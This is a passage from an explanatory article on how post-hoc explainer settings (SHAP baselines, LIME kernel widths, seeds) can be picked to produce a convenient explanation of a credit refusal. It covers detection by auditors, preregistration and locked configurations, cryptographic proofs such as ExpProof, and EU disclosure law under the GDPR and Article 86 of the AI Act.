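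A conditional statement can keep more detail. "Compared with people who barely passed, debt was the largest factor" is exact, and results from other baselines don't contradict it. A lender that has to name a main reason can use the comparison its rules prescribe and state that comparison in the letter. The rules then determine which answer to report, but they don't make it robust to the choice of baseline.

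In other cases, the explanations disagree because the model behaves differently for different groups. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions, which explainers divide among features in different ways, and to dependence between features, which matters when explainers treat absent features differently. Its method splits the data into regions where these effects are weaker and explains each region separately. In the product model $x_1 \cdot x_2$, suppose $x_1$ is 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for everyone else, and $x_2$ is debt. For an applicant at (1, 1), the two features share the credit equally under the baseline (0, 0), but debt gets all of it under (1, 0). Among the self-employed, the model is just $x_2$, so the disagreement over how to divide the interaction disappears.

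A drawback of the split is that the explanation can no longer show what being self-employed contributed. *GRANITE* also works best when effects change abruptly. If they change smoothly, full agreement may require too many regions for the result to be readable.

If neither a weaker statement nor a split is useful, the analyst should report that the model's output doesn't support naming a main factor without first choosing a comparison, and show the attributions for each comparison. For the refused applicant, these are the three rows of the credit table, each labelled with its comparison group.

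## How settings can be picked for the explanation they give

Explanation shopping means trying several configurations and reporting only the one whose explanation suits the person reporting it. For example, a lender that has explained a refusal under three baselines could send the applicant only the result it prefers instead of all three. The attributions may be exact for that baseline, but they mislead because the applicant assumes the lender chose the baseline to answer the applicant's question, not for the result it gave.

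People can deliberately pick settings to get the explanation they want. In the credit example, a lender that would rather not discuss how it treats debt could report only the comparison with the average applicant, which ranks credit history as the most important factor.

An analyst can also pick settings for the explanation they give without noticing. They run LIME, get a strange result, change the kernel width, and stop once the explanation looks right. Suppose each configuration independently has a 30% chance of giving the explanation the analyst expects. With up to five tries, the analyst will report that explanation 83% of the time, although most configurations don't support it.

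Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found signs of this habit. They showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions, and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 32% of cases, participants said they chose an explanation because it matched their intuition better. Of the 14 who had met such disagreements at work, half used personal heuristics, such as a favourite algorithm, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The study was small and compared explainers rather than settings, so it doesn't show how often people adjust settings until they like the result.

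Changing settings after seeing an explanation can also be legitimate. Suppose an analyst discovers that missing debt ratings entered the background data as zeros, corrects them and reruns SHAP. The zeros were a mistake whatever the attributions were, so the analyst can justify the correction without mentioning them. "History looked too important" is not such a justification, because it depends on the attributions. Even correcting real faults can bias the results if the analyst looks for them only after an unwelcome explanation. To avoid this, the analyst should run the same checks on configurations that gave welcome results, and keep the output from before the correction.

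### Who gains

A bank facing a discrimination complaint has a reason to pick a flattering explanation, while an engineer debugging their own company's model has little. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations are unreliable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The provider chooses the explainer, its parameters and sometimes the reference data, which gives it enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, list three main motives for using that freedom: avoiding liability, acting on the provider's own beliefs, and increasing profit.

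In lending, the provider gains by giving a reason in its letter that the applicant is unlikely to challenge. The applicant may then work on the wrong problem. In the credit example, one point less debt raises the score by 3, while one more point of history raises it by only 1. An applicant who is told only about their history could spend a year improving it and raise their score less than they would have by reducing their debt.

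A hiring agency might prefer to tell a rejected candidate that they lacked experience rather than mention a gap in employment, which could raise questions about parental leave. Goethals and colleagues point out that whoever provides the explanation may not own the model. An agency that buys its scoring model from another company may be unable to change the model but may still control the explainer's settings.

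In published research, authors who choose settings to get a particular explanation gain a clearer story or a conclusion that pleases a sponsor. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, give the example of a pharmaceutical company that wants to show that a drug is not associated with harm. They also note that one author could select a convenient explanation without the co-authors knowing.

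### How likely a convenient explanation is

Suppose a lender would like debt to drop out of an applicant's top three features, and each of 20 independent configurations has a 10% chance of producing that result. The probability that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Even seven configurations would give a probability of just over one half.

Real configurations are usually correlated, because they explain the same model and input and often share background rows. Suppose the 20 configurations combine four backgrounds with five sample counts, and only the background affects whether debt drops out. The lender then has only four independent tries, and the probability falls to $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. If all 20 configurations always agreed, it would be 10%. The probability can also be higher than it would be under independence. If ten configurations each dropped debt for a different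 tenth of applicants, the lender could find one that drops it for any applicant, compared with 65% of applicants if the ten were independent.

The 10% also needs a clear meaning. For one applicant, a fixed baseline and enough samples, debt either drops out or it doesn't. The 10% therefore has to be a share of applicants, and the analyst can estimate the real probability by running the sensitivity analysis on many past cases. Suppose they run 20 configurations on 100 refusals, with these results:

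| Refusals | Configurations that drop debt | Chance that five random configurations include one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 20 | 2 of 20 | 45% |
| 20 | 8 of 20 | 95% |

Debt drops out in 10% of all the runs, as in the first calculation. But someone who tried all 20 configurations would find a convenient explanation for only 40% of the refusals, not 88%. The last column uses the formula

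$$1 - \binom{m-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

where $m$ is the number of configurations, $d$ is the number that drop the feature, and $k$ is the number tried. Averaged over the 100 refusals, five tries succeed 28% of the time, compared with 41% for independent configurations. These estimates cover only the listed configurations, and a longer list can only raise the share of refusals with at least one convenient explanation.

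For random seeds, the original formula applies to a single applicant if the analyst uses that applicant's own rate, not the average. Comparing pairs of runs can exaggerate this rate. Five runs make ten pairs, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* cautions that the pairs are not independent observations, because they share runs. If one run differs from four identical ones, four of the ten pairs disagree, although only one of the five runs was unusual.

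Someone who wants to hide a feature sometimes needs to try only a few runs. The German Credit applicant's top three features kept changing across five SHAP runs, even though the prediction was confident. Whichever feature someone wanted to hide, at least two of those runs would have left it out of the top three.

### What the experiments varied

Sharma and colleagues tested how easily someone could search for a model that gives a preferred explanation, a practice they call X-hacking. They varied the model and how it was trained, but not SHAP's settings. For each of 23 datasets, they trained a random forest and found its most important feature, then let an automated program train other models for an hour. They checked whether the feature still ranked in the top three in models that were more accurate than the random forest. For about a third of the datasets, they found no more accurate model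 in which the feature fell out of the top three. For about another third, it fell out in nearly all of the more accurate models.

They also searched for models with high accuracy and low importance for a chosen feature, covering 92 features. They describe Bayesian search as about three times faster than random search for most features. They base this on average lead times of three hours where Bayesian search did better and 55 minutes where random search did better. For 20 of the features, neither search found an acceptable model.

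In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could change a feature's SHAP values without losing accuracy only if other features carried some of the same information. Independent features don't give the same protection against someone picking a baseline for the explanation it produces. In the credit example, changing the baseline changes the main reason even if income, debt and history are unrelated and the lender's formula stays the same. Changing only the explainer's settings also doesn't affect accuracy, since every prediction stays the same.

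Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two automated training programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each dataset, they took the models that performed almost as well as the best one and found the feature that most often ranked near the top. Their hackability score is one minus the share of these models in which that feature ranked near the top. AutoGluon's scores were mostly close to zero when only models very close to the best were included, while H2O's were much higher.

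This difference may partly reflect how the researchers measured importance. They used the same measure for all of AutoGluon's models, but a different one for H2O's deep learning models than for its others. Their claim that a score of zero leaves no room for manipulation is too strong. If every model ranks income in the top three but the models disagree about the other two places, the score is zero, yet someone could still choose a model whose top three leaves out sex.

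Fairwashing means making an unfair model appear fair through its explanation. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) varied the explanation itself, using simple models that imitate an unfair one. On four datasets, they found simple models that were less than half as unfair as the original but still matched most of its decisions, from more than 81% on one dataset to more than 96% on another. Making the simple models fairer barely reduced this match, called fidelity, so high fidelity doesn't show that an explanation is honest. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that quality scores can also be manipulated through their own settings.

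Explainer settings can also contribute to fairwashing, because an unrepresentative background sample can lower a feature's apparent importance. A SHAP attribution of zero for sex wouldn't prove that a model is fair, even if nobody had chosen the settings to produce it. With independent replacement, the model could be using another feature that carries the same information. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, conclude that explanations computed after training cannot certify a model's fairness.

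*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that describe a change that would have altered the decision. Under the paper's definition, the provider first states how it ranks possible explanations, for example by how few features they change. It then cherry-picks if it reports any explanation other than the highest-ranked one its procedure can produce. In the paper's fictional example, Bob tells Alice that she would have received a loan if she had €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He has said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes, but he doesn't tell her that the model would have accepted her if she were a man, which is only one change.

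The definition doesn't apply directly to SHAP or LIME, because analysts rarely rank baselines or kernel widths. The closest they can come is to state the explanation's purpose in advance and then check whether the reported settings suit that purpose better than the alternatives. Even when a provider states a ranking, it may have looked at the explanations first and chosen a ranking that favours the one it wants.

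None of these studies documents a real lender, employer or researcher shopping for an explanation. Sharma and colleagues say they present no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild". But these studies were not designed to search court records or news reports, and shopping leaves few traces, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence of how common shopping is.

### What an outsider can detect

An outsider can learn very little from a single explanation. An applicant who receives the attributions (−2, −3, −5) and knows their own score is −5 can work out that the baseline scores 5, because the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. But the average applicant and the applicants who barely passed both score 5, so the applicant can't tell which comparison the lender used. An applicant who also knew the lender's formula could recover the whole baseline. For example, history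 has a coefficient of 1, so its attribution of −5 means that the baseline's history rating is 5 points higher than theirs. But few applicants would have the formula, and this calculation doesn't work for a neural network. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a user who gets one explanation from a remote service cannot rule out that it hides a discriminatory reason.

An outsider who has the full configuration can judge whether the baseline suits the stated purpose and whether the sample count is high enough. They can also ask about odd choices, such as background data from a single month. But they can't see how many other configurations the provider tried.

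An outsider with access to the model and the explainer can confirm the reported attributions and test the conclusion under other settings. If the main reason changes with the seed, the explanation is too unreliable to support the conclusion, whether or not anyone picked the settings to get that explanation. But as Hinns and colleagues point out, reproducing a result only shows that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may have run other procedures without reporting them.

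Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed to prefer explanations with few changes but also avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first 10 cases would have found nothing wrong, but in 8 of the first 100, the provider had passed over an explanation with fewer changes. Checking many cases can expose cherry-picking if the provider has committed to a clear rule.

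Quality scores were much less useful for detection. In another experiment, the researchers used many seeds to compare explanations that could change any feature with explanations that could change only non-sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations scored better, needing fewer changes on average. An auditor looking for unusually poor scores would have missed the restriction in those cases.

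An auditor is more likely to catch a lender who shops for seeds than one who shops for baselines, because reruns show how often each result should occur. Suppose an auditor examines 50 refusal letters, and reruns with new seeds drop debt from the top three 10% of the time for each applicant. About 5 letters should leave out debt. If the lender drew a new seed for each letter, the probability that 20 or more would leave it out by chance is less than one in a million. The auditor can't do this calculation for baselines, because lenders don't draw them at random, so there is no expected number to compare with.

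Sharma and colleagues suggest another check, in which a reviewer runs many plausible analyses and sees where the reported value falls among the results. They consider a value at the extreme end consistent with manipulation. For explainer settings, an extreme value is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because an honest analyst's purpose may require an unusual baseline. The check can also miss manipulation, since a dishonest analyst may find a convenient explanation in the middle of the range.

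### How far the comparison with p-hacking goes

Sharma and colleagues describe X-hacking as a form of p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report only those with statistically significant results. The comparison works well for selective reporting, because each reported analysis may be defensible by itself but readers don't see the rest. Such reporting can happen, in their words, "whether or not there is a conscious desire to mislead".

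The comparison holds less well for correcting the problem. A significance test has a null hypothesis, such as "the drug has no effect", and an error rate. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% error rate and every null hypothesis is true, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Researchers can compensate by setting a stricter threshold for each test.

An explanation that puts history first is correct for the baseline used, so the 10% in the earlier calculation is not an error rate. Because there are no false positives, a lender that has tried 20 baselines can't make up for it with a stricter threshold.

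The comparison fits precision settings better because runs with different seeds estimate the same target, so a ranking can be wrong. Goldwasser and Hooker's tests limit how often that happens. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses simulated random explanations only as a reference for the size of a disagreement, not as a null hypothesis, and warns that exceeding this reference doesn't guarantee statistical significance.

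Replication is also less useful against explanation shopping than against p-hacking. A p-hacked result often depends on chance, so another team that collects new data may fail to reproduce it. But a team that reruns SHAP with the lender's chosen baseline and enough samples will get the same attributions, whatever the lender's reason for choosing that baseline. To learn the reason, the team would need a record the lender made before seeing the results.

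## Fixing and recording the settings in advance

A preregistration is a dated record of the settings and planned analysis, written before the analyst sees the explanations. If a lender records in April that it will compare refused applicants with people who barely passed, it can't have picked that comparison in May to change what one applicant's letter says. An auditor can also check the letters against the record.

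The record has to be specific enough that two analysts following it separately would arrive at the same configuration.

### A preregistration for a lender

The lender in this invented example scores applicants on 20 features. It uses SHAP to find the main factors behind each refusal and LIME to estimate the effect of owing a little less.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 30 April, before any of the cases existed |
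| Model and output | Credit model 4.2. Explain the score in points, not the decision |
| Reader | Refused applicants who want to know how they differ from people who barely passed |
| Cases | All refusals from 1 to 31 May |
| Statements to test | A: Debt counted against the applicant and was one of the two largest factors. B: Owing up to €4,000 less would have raised the score |
| Background population | Every applicant from the 12 months to 31 March who scored 0 to 10 points above the cut-off, with independent replacement of absent features |
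| Stopping rule | Start with 2,000 coalitions. If the standard error of debt's attribution, or of its gap to any other feature, is above 0.5 points, start again with four times as many, up to 128,000. Call any difference below two standard errors unresolved |
| Kernel width | Vary only debt and income, using 5,000 copies and no ridge penalty. Set the width to half the distance that €4,000 of debt represents. If the line's typical error on fresh copies is above 1 point, report that no single slope fits |
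| Seeds | Compute each seed from the case number, the attempt number and the first national lottery draw after 30 April. Rerun every tenth case with a new seed and report both results |
| Alternative configurations | Replace the background with all applicants, borrowers who repaid in full, applicants 0 to 5 points above the cut-off, and applicants 0 to 20 points above it. Run all four on every case |
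| Wording if they agree | "Your debt counted against you. It was one of the two largest factors in every comparison we made." |
| Wording if they disagree | "Compared with applicants who barely passed, the largest factors were [features]. Compared with [group], they were [features]." |
| Pilot history | 40 refusals from February, excluded from the results. Tried five definitions of "barely passed" and two kernel widths |
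| Deviations | For each one: the date, the change, the reason, which explanations anyone had already seen, and the results before and after |

The lottery numbers don't exist yet on 30 April, so the lender can't try out seeds. The stopping rule depends on the estimate's precision, not on which feature is ahead, so the lender can't stop as soon as it likes the ranking. Writing both letters in advance prevents the lender from softening the wording after an inconvenient result.

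An entry in the deviation log might read: "9 May. We removed 212 background rows that stored missing debt as zero. We found them in a routine data check. We had already explained 60 cases, so we reran them all, and the result for statement A changed in four." This lets a reader judge whether the correction was reasonable and how much it mattered.

### Why rules are often better than numbers

In the earlier kernel-width example, €4,000 of debt was half a standard deviation, so the rule gives a width of 0.25. If the standard deviation rises from €8,000 to €10,000 the following year, the rule gives 0.2. A width fixed at 0.25 would then correspond to a change of €5,000, so the explanation would cover larger changes than the lender intended.

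The number of samples needed also varies too much between cases for a single number to work well, as the tests by Slack and colleagues showed. A rule based on the standard error sets a suitable number for each case.

The rule must leave nothing to judgement. "Draw enough samples for stable results" would let an analyst stop at a convenient moment. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) watched six doctoral students fill in a preregistration form, and several struggled to be this specific. One considered registering both the mean and the mode for filling in missing values, and another wanted to register both classification and regression. Registering two options is fine if the analyst also records whether to report both or how to choose between them.

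When a rule selects the background data, new rows can change the baseline that an explanation uses for comparison. In the earlier credit example, the refused applicant's debt rating of 5 got an attribution of −3 against an average of 4. If the average fell to 3.5, the attribution would become −4.5, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. The lender should therefore keep a copy of the rows that the rule selected for each explanation. Thresholds such as the 1-point error limit are better as fixed numbers, since they reflect what matters to the reader.

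### Why pilot cases must be kept apart

An analyst usually has to try a few settings before writing a sensible plan. Because the analyst has then already seen the explanations for the cases used in the trial, those cases can't also serve as evidence.

Suppose each of the five definitions of "barely passed" would support statement A for 60% of refusals in the long run. If their results were independent, the definition with the highest pilot score would support it for about 69% of the 40 pilot cases on average, by luck. The figure for the May refusals would be about 60%. The gap would be smaller if the definitions overlapped, but including the pilot cases in the final result would still bias it upwards.

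The analyst can learn some things about the May cases without seeing any attributions, such as how many values are missing or whether any features fall outside the range of the background data. Hofman and colleagues similarly gave the students training data with shuffled outcomes, so the students could look at each variable by itself but could not see which ones predicted the outcome.

The analyst can also change settings in response to pilot results if they write down the conditions first. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives the example of a researcher who plans to add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%. The lender could plan to explain a change of €2,000 instead of €4,000 if the error of LIME's line exceeds the limit in more than a quarter of the pilot cases.

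### Locking the configuration of a deployed system

A lender that explains thousands of refusals can't preregister settings for each one. It can instead fix a single configuration, apply it to every case, and record the date and reason for any change.

1. Store the settings, the background rows and the rules in one file with a version number, and record that number with every explanation.
2. List in advance the events that allow a change, such as a new model version, a data error, or background data more than 12 months old.
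3. Write down the proposed change and its reason before computing any explanations with it.
4. Run the old and new configurations on the same held-out cases with the same model, and record how often the main reason changes.
5. Apply the new version from a stated date. If the old version contained an error, decide whether to correct earlier letters as well.

The comparison in step 4 matters because lenders often change the model and the background data together. If debt was the main reason in 40% of letters before an update and 15% after it, testing each change separately shows which one caused the drop.

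Someone outside the team should be able to confirm when the plan was written. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving time-stamped versions of it in the project's code repository, which takes almost no effort, but the owner of a private repository can alter its history. A lender that wants to keep its settings confidential could give an auditor a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Registration services such as AsPredicted also let authors keep a time-stamped plan private.

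Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to help less with deployed predictive models, because new data eventually reveals when a model has fitted its test data too closely. Explanations don't get this check. Whether a borrower repays or defaults tests the lender's prediction, but not whether the lender chose a suitable baseline for explaining it. The case for a dated record is therefore stronger for explainer settings than for the model.

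### Evidence from machine learning

Hofman and colleagues' form has two phases. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the outcome and the measure of success. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record the model's details, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first plan. An analyst could split explainer settings the same way, fixing the purpose and the comparison group first and adding the precision settings after a pilot.

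In 90-minute sessions, the six students used the form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five saw benefits in it. But when the researchers asked the students what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described going back to the test data, which the form is meant to prevent. The interviewers also had to remind several students to commit to their choices. The study shows that people can use such a form but need training. It had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the form improves results.

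Vaccaro's template is for experiments that treat AI agents as participants, for example to see whether they share human biases. It requires researchers to disclose their pilot history, list every configuration they plan to run, report the results of all of them, and confirm that data collection has not begun. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates are pulled towards a number they have just seen (anchoring). Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and other choices, the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. The experiment didn't test whether the template prevents this kind of selective reporting.

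Vaccaro also cites research finding that preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with less selective reporting, although Hofman and colleagues caution that researchers who preregister may already be more careful.

Neither Hofman and colleagues nor Vaccaro tested preregistered explainer settings, so their work supports the practice only by analogy. Preregistration is unusual in the field. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues do not require it. They add that researchers elsewhere report more stress and longer projects when they preregister, but recommend it overall.

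### A bad setting fixed early stays bad

Preregistration can't make an unsuitable baseline suitable. Hofman and colleagues make the same point about predictive models, noting that a researcher can register a measure of success that has little to do with real use. One of their students registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean, later decided that the mode was better, and kept the mean because of the plan.

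An analyst doesn't have to keep a setting they now believe is wrong. Vaccaro's template accepts deviations that researchers disclose and justify. The analyst can change the setting, explain why, and report the results from both versions, so that a reader who finds the reason unconvincing still has the original result.

### Registering after looking

An analyst could try 20 configurations, choose one, and then register it as if it had been the original plan. To address this, Vaccaro would require a pilot history and a signed statement. These requirements make lying riskier, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can still do it.

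A lender can offer stronger evidence by registering its settings before the applications arrive, since nobody can have seen explanations of refusals that haven't happened. This also stops the lender from choosing a different configuration for each applicant. In the earlier example, each of ten configurations dropped debt from the explanations for a different tenth of applicants. A lender that had to fix one configuration beforehand could hide debt from only a tenth of applicants instead of all of them.

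But the lender may already know from past cases that one baseline usually makes debt look minor, and register that one. Early registration doesn't prevent this, so the plan also needs to justify the baseline and list alternatives that someone outside the lender can examine.

Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a preferred result. The same concern applies to explainers, since a single SHAP run may take only a few seconds.

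### Whether open data and robustness checks do the same work

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that readers can judge findings without knowing what researchers originally planned, if they have clear reasons for the methods, public data and code, and checks of whether the conclusions hold under other reasonable methods. If a researcher planned one test and used another, Rubin would rather know why the second test is appropriate than why the plan changed. Rubin also rejects fraud prevention as a reason to preregister, because someone willing to delete data could also collect it first and register the plan afterwards.

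This argument is particularly strong for settings that define the question, such as the baseline. An attribution is correct for its baseline no matter when the analyst chose that baseline, and a good reason for comparing applicants with people who barely passed is equally good before or after the analysis. Preregistration adds little if researchers publish the model, the data and the results for every reasonable configuration, because readers can then run any comparison the researchers left out.

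A refused applicant, by contrast, has only the letter, because the lender will not publish its model and can't publish other applicants' records. Vaccaro makes a related point that open code lets others reproduce the final analysis but doesn't reveal earlier versions, which busy reviewers are left to look for. Preregistration is therefore most useful where outsiders can't rerun the explainer.

### Reporting the settings afterwards

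Readers also need to know which settings the analyst finally used. All ten items in Sarpong and Commey's checklist have some bearing on this.

| Item | What to report about the settings |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | Whether the attributions explain a score, a probability or something else |
| R2. Features and display | How features or image segments are grouped, and whether the display keeps signs and sizes |
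| R3. Baseline or reference distribution | The baseline, or the background population and the number of rows |
| R4. Value function or perturbation distribution | How the explainer replaces absent features or alters copies. LIME's kernel width fits here, though the item doesn't name it |
| R5. Path or sampling design | The path and number of steps, or the way of sampling coalitions and their number |
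| R6. Axioms | Which mathematical guarantees hold under these settings, such as completeness |
| R7. Approximation and randomness | Error, sample count, seeds and signs of convergence |
| R8. Sanity checks | Whether the attributions change when the model's weights are random |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | The scores, together with their own settings, such as the size of the noise |
| R10. Known failure modes | Problems likely under these settings, such as independent replacement with correlated features |

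Sarpong and Commey fill in the list for a credit model with 14 features, using SHAP with 1,000 reference rows from the training data. Under R7, they report an exact computation with no sampling error. That is true for those 1,000 rows, but they describe the reference as the training distribution. Another 1,000 rows would give slightly different attributions, which could change the order of two nearly equal features.

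Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline or present the result as the only correct one. This is a sensible rule for interpreting attributions, but it doesn't help to detect baseline shopping. A lender that fixed its baseline in April and one that picked it from 20 candidates in May could fill in all ten items of their checklist identically. Recording the date of each choice, the reason for it, and the other configurations the lender ran would distinguish the two. They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an established standard.

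### Proving that the settings stayed the same

A customer who receives an explanation normally has to trust that the provider used the settings it registered. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to reduce the need for that trust while keeping the model secret.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a code that hides them but no longer matches if the provider changes them. It can commit to LIME's settings in the same way or make them public.
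2. The customer sends an input and a random number. The program combines this number with one that the provider committed to earlier, so neither side can choose the seed alone.
3. The provider returns the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the stated calculation without revealing the weights.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

With standard LIME and neural networks, the provider needed at most about 1.5 minutes to create a proof, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. A version that first searches for the nearest point with a different prediction took almost five minutes per proof. The networks were very small, with two layers of 16 units, and LIME used only 300 altered copies. At 1.5 minutes each, creating proofs for 9,000 explanations one after another would take a server more than nine days.

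The proof can't show that the provider chose good settings. For the function $t - 1.5\sin t$ discussed earlier, a narrow kernel gives a negative slope at zero and a wide one gives a positive slope. A provider could commit to either width and produce valid proofs for every customer. If the provider commits to a width without publishing it, customers know the width has stayed the same but not what it is.

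The experiments also show why a provider must commit to the right settings. Yadav and colleagues drew copies with a standard deviation of 0.2 per feature and used LIME's default kernel width. Under their formula, a typical copy keeps about 93% of its weight, so the spread of the copies sets the neighbourhood and the kernel hardly matters. This fits their finding that removing the kernel made little difference to fidelity. A provider that committed to the kernel width but not the spread could still change the neighbourhood being explained.

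Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that *ExpProof* also can't detect when a developer has trained a model to give harmless-looking explanations. The main benefit of *ExpProof* is that it stops a provider from changing the model, the committed settings or the seed for a particular customer.

### Whether EU law requires disclosure

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted this right in February 2025, after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

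The privacy blog datenschutz notizen quotes the court's central requirement that the company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, summarises the purpose as letting people understand which of their data the company used. That wording concerns how the company reached its decision and doesn't expressly cover the baseline, sample count or kernel width of an explainer the company runs afterwards.

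Leaving out the comparison group could still be risky for a lender that relies on SHAP for its explanation, because an applicant who doesn't know the group may challenge the wrong thing. One could therefore reasonably argue that an intelligible explanation must name the group, but this is an inference from the court's wording. Companies also can't settle the matter themselves by claiming a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that they must take such a claim to an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

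Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, the right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Article 86 doesn't expressly require explainer settings and, unlike Regulation B in the United States, names no comparison groups.

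The start date of Article 86 is less certain. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before this year's amendment to the Act, gives 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment moved the obligations in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is outside those sections, in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

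On that reading, the right has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the delayed Section 1, so a lender could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles the question, it is safer to treat Article 86 as already in force.
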